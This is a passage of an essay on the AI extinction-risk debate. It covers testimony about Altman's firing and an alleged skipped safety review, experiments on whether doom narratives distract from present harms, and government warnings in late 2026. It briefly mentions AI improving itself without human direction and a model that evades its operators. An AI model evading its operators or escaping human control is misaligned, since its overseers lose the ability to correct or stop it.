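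Safety played a part in Altman's firing. Toner told a podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. She said the board was already seriously discussing firing him by then (Fortune, 2024). Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she didn't believe this was true. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight. Boards in other industries, such as banking, could fire a chief executive on the same grounds.

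Most of this testimony comes from people who had turned against Altman, and they disagree on some points. After the dismissal, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner had suggested it and that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. Toner denied both points, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The testimony became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

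Altman has supplied better evidence that these ideas shaped the company. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's writing helped create two of the companies he now wants to stop. Altman's statement also supports one of Gebru and Torres's claims, that talk of an AI apocalypse can encourage people to build AGI before someone less careful does.

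### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* quotes the best-known version of this complaint, a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Crary says longtermism encourages us to downplay AI's harms and environmental damage. Gebru and Torres add that companies have a motive to present themselves as protecting humanity from extinction, because doing so lets them go on selling unsafe products and avoid responsibility for the harm those products do.

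Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about AI's other harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants thought the immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

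In one conflicting result, from the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was probably noise, since it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests and didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

We can't infer from these experiments what happens inside governments. A reader can rate both bias and extinction as very worrying, but a minister has to divide a limited budget and limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accordingly treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

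In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found little support in politics for the distraction claim. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that fear of extinction caused the surge of investment in AI, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but readers can check the Californian laws. A few laws don't show how legislators would have spent their time if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the researchers accept that there may be some trade-off.

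The suspicion about motives has firmer evidence. In June 2023, weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials against classifying general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. Warning of extinction in public while resisting a particular regulation in private is inconsistent at the least, but it doesn't show that the warning distracted the officials.

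By late 2026 warnings were also coming from people with no obvious connection to effective altruism or Silicon Valley. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. The same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both came more than three years after Piquard's article, and neither is connected to anything Legros wrote.

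The TESCREAL label hardly fits Burnham or the editors of *Qiushi*. But they may have borrowed from the same sources, since the idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and reached a wide audience through Bostrom. Governments also have their own reasons to want control of a powerful technology. Their alarm is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real, but it makes it harder to dismiss the fear of extinction as a concern of only a few rich men in California.

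Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A disclosure rule could apply to a hiring system that rejects qualified women as easily as to a model that evades its operators, but that will depend on what the negotiators count as an incident.
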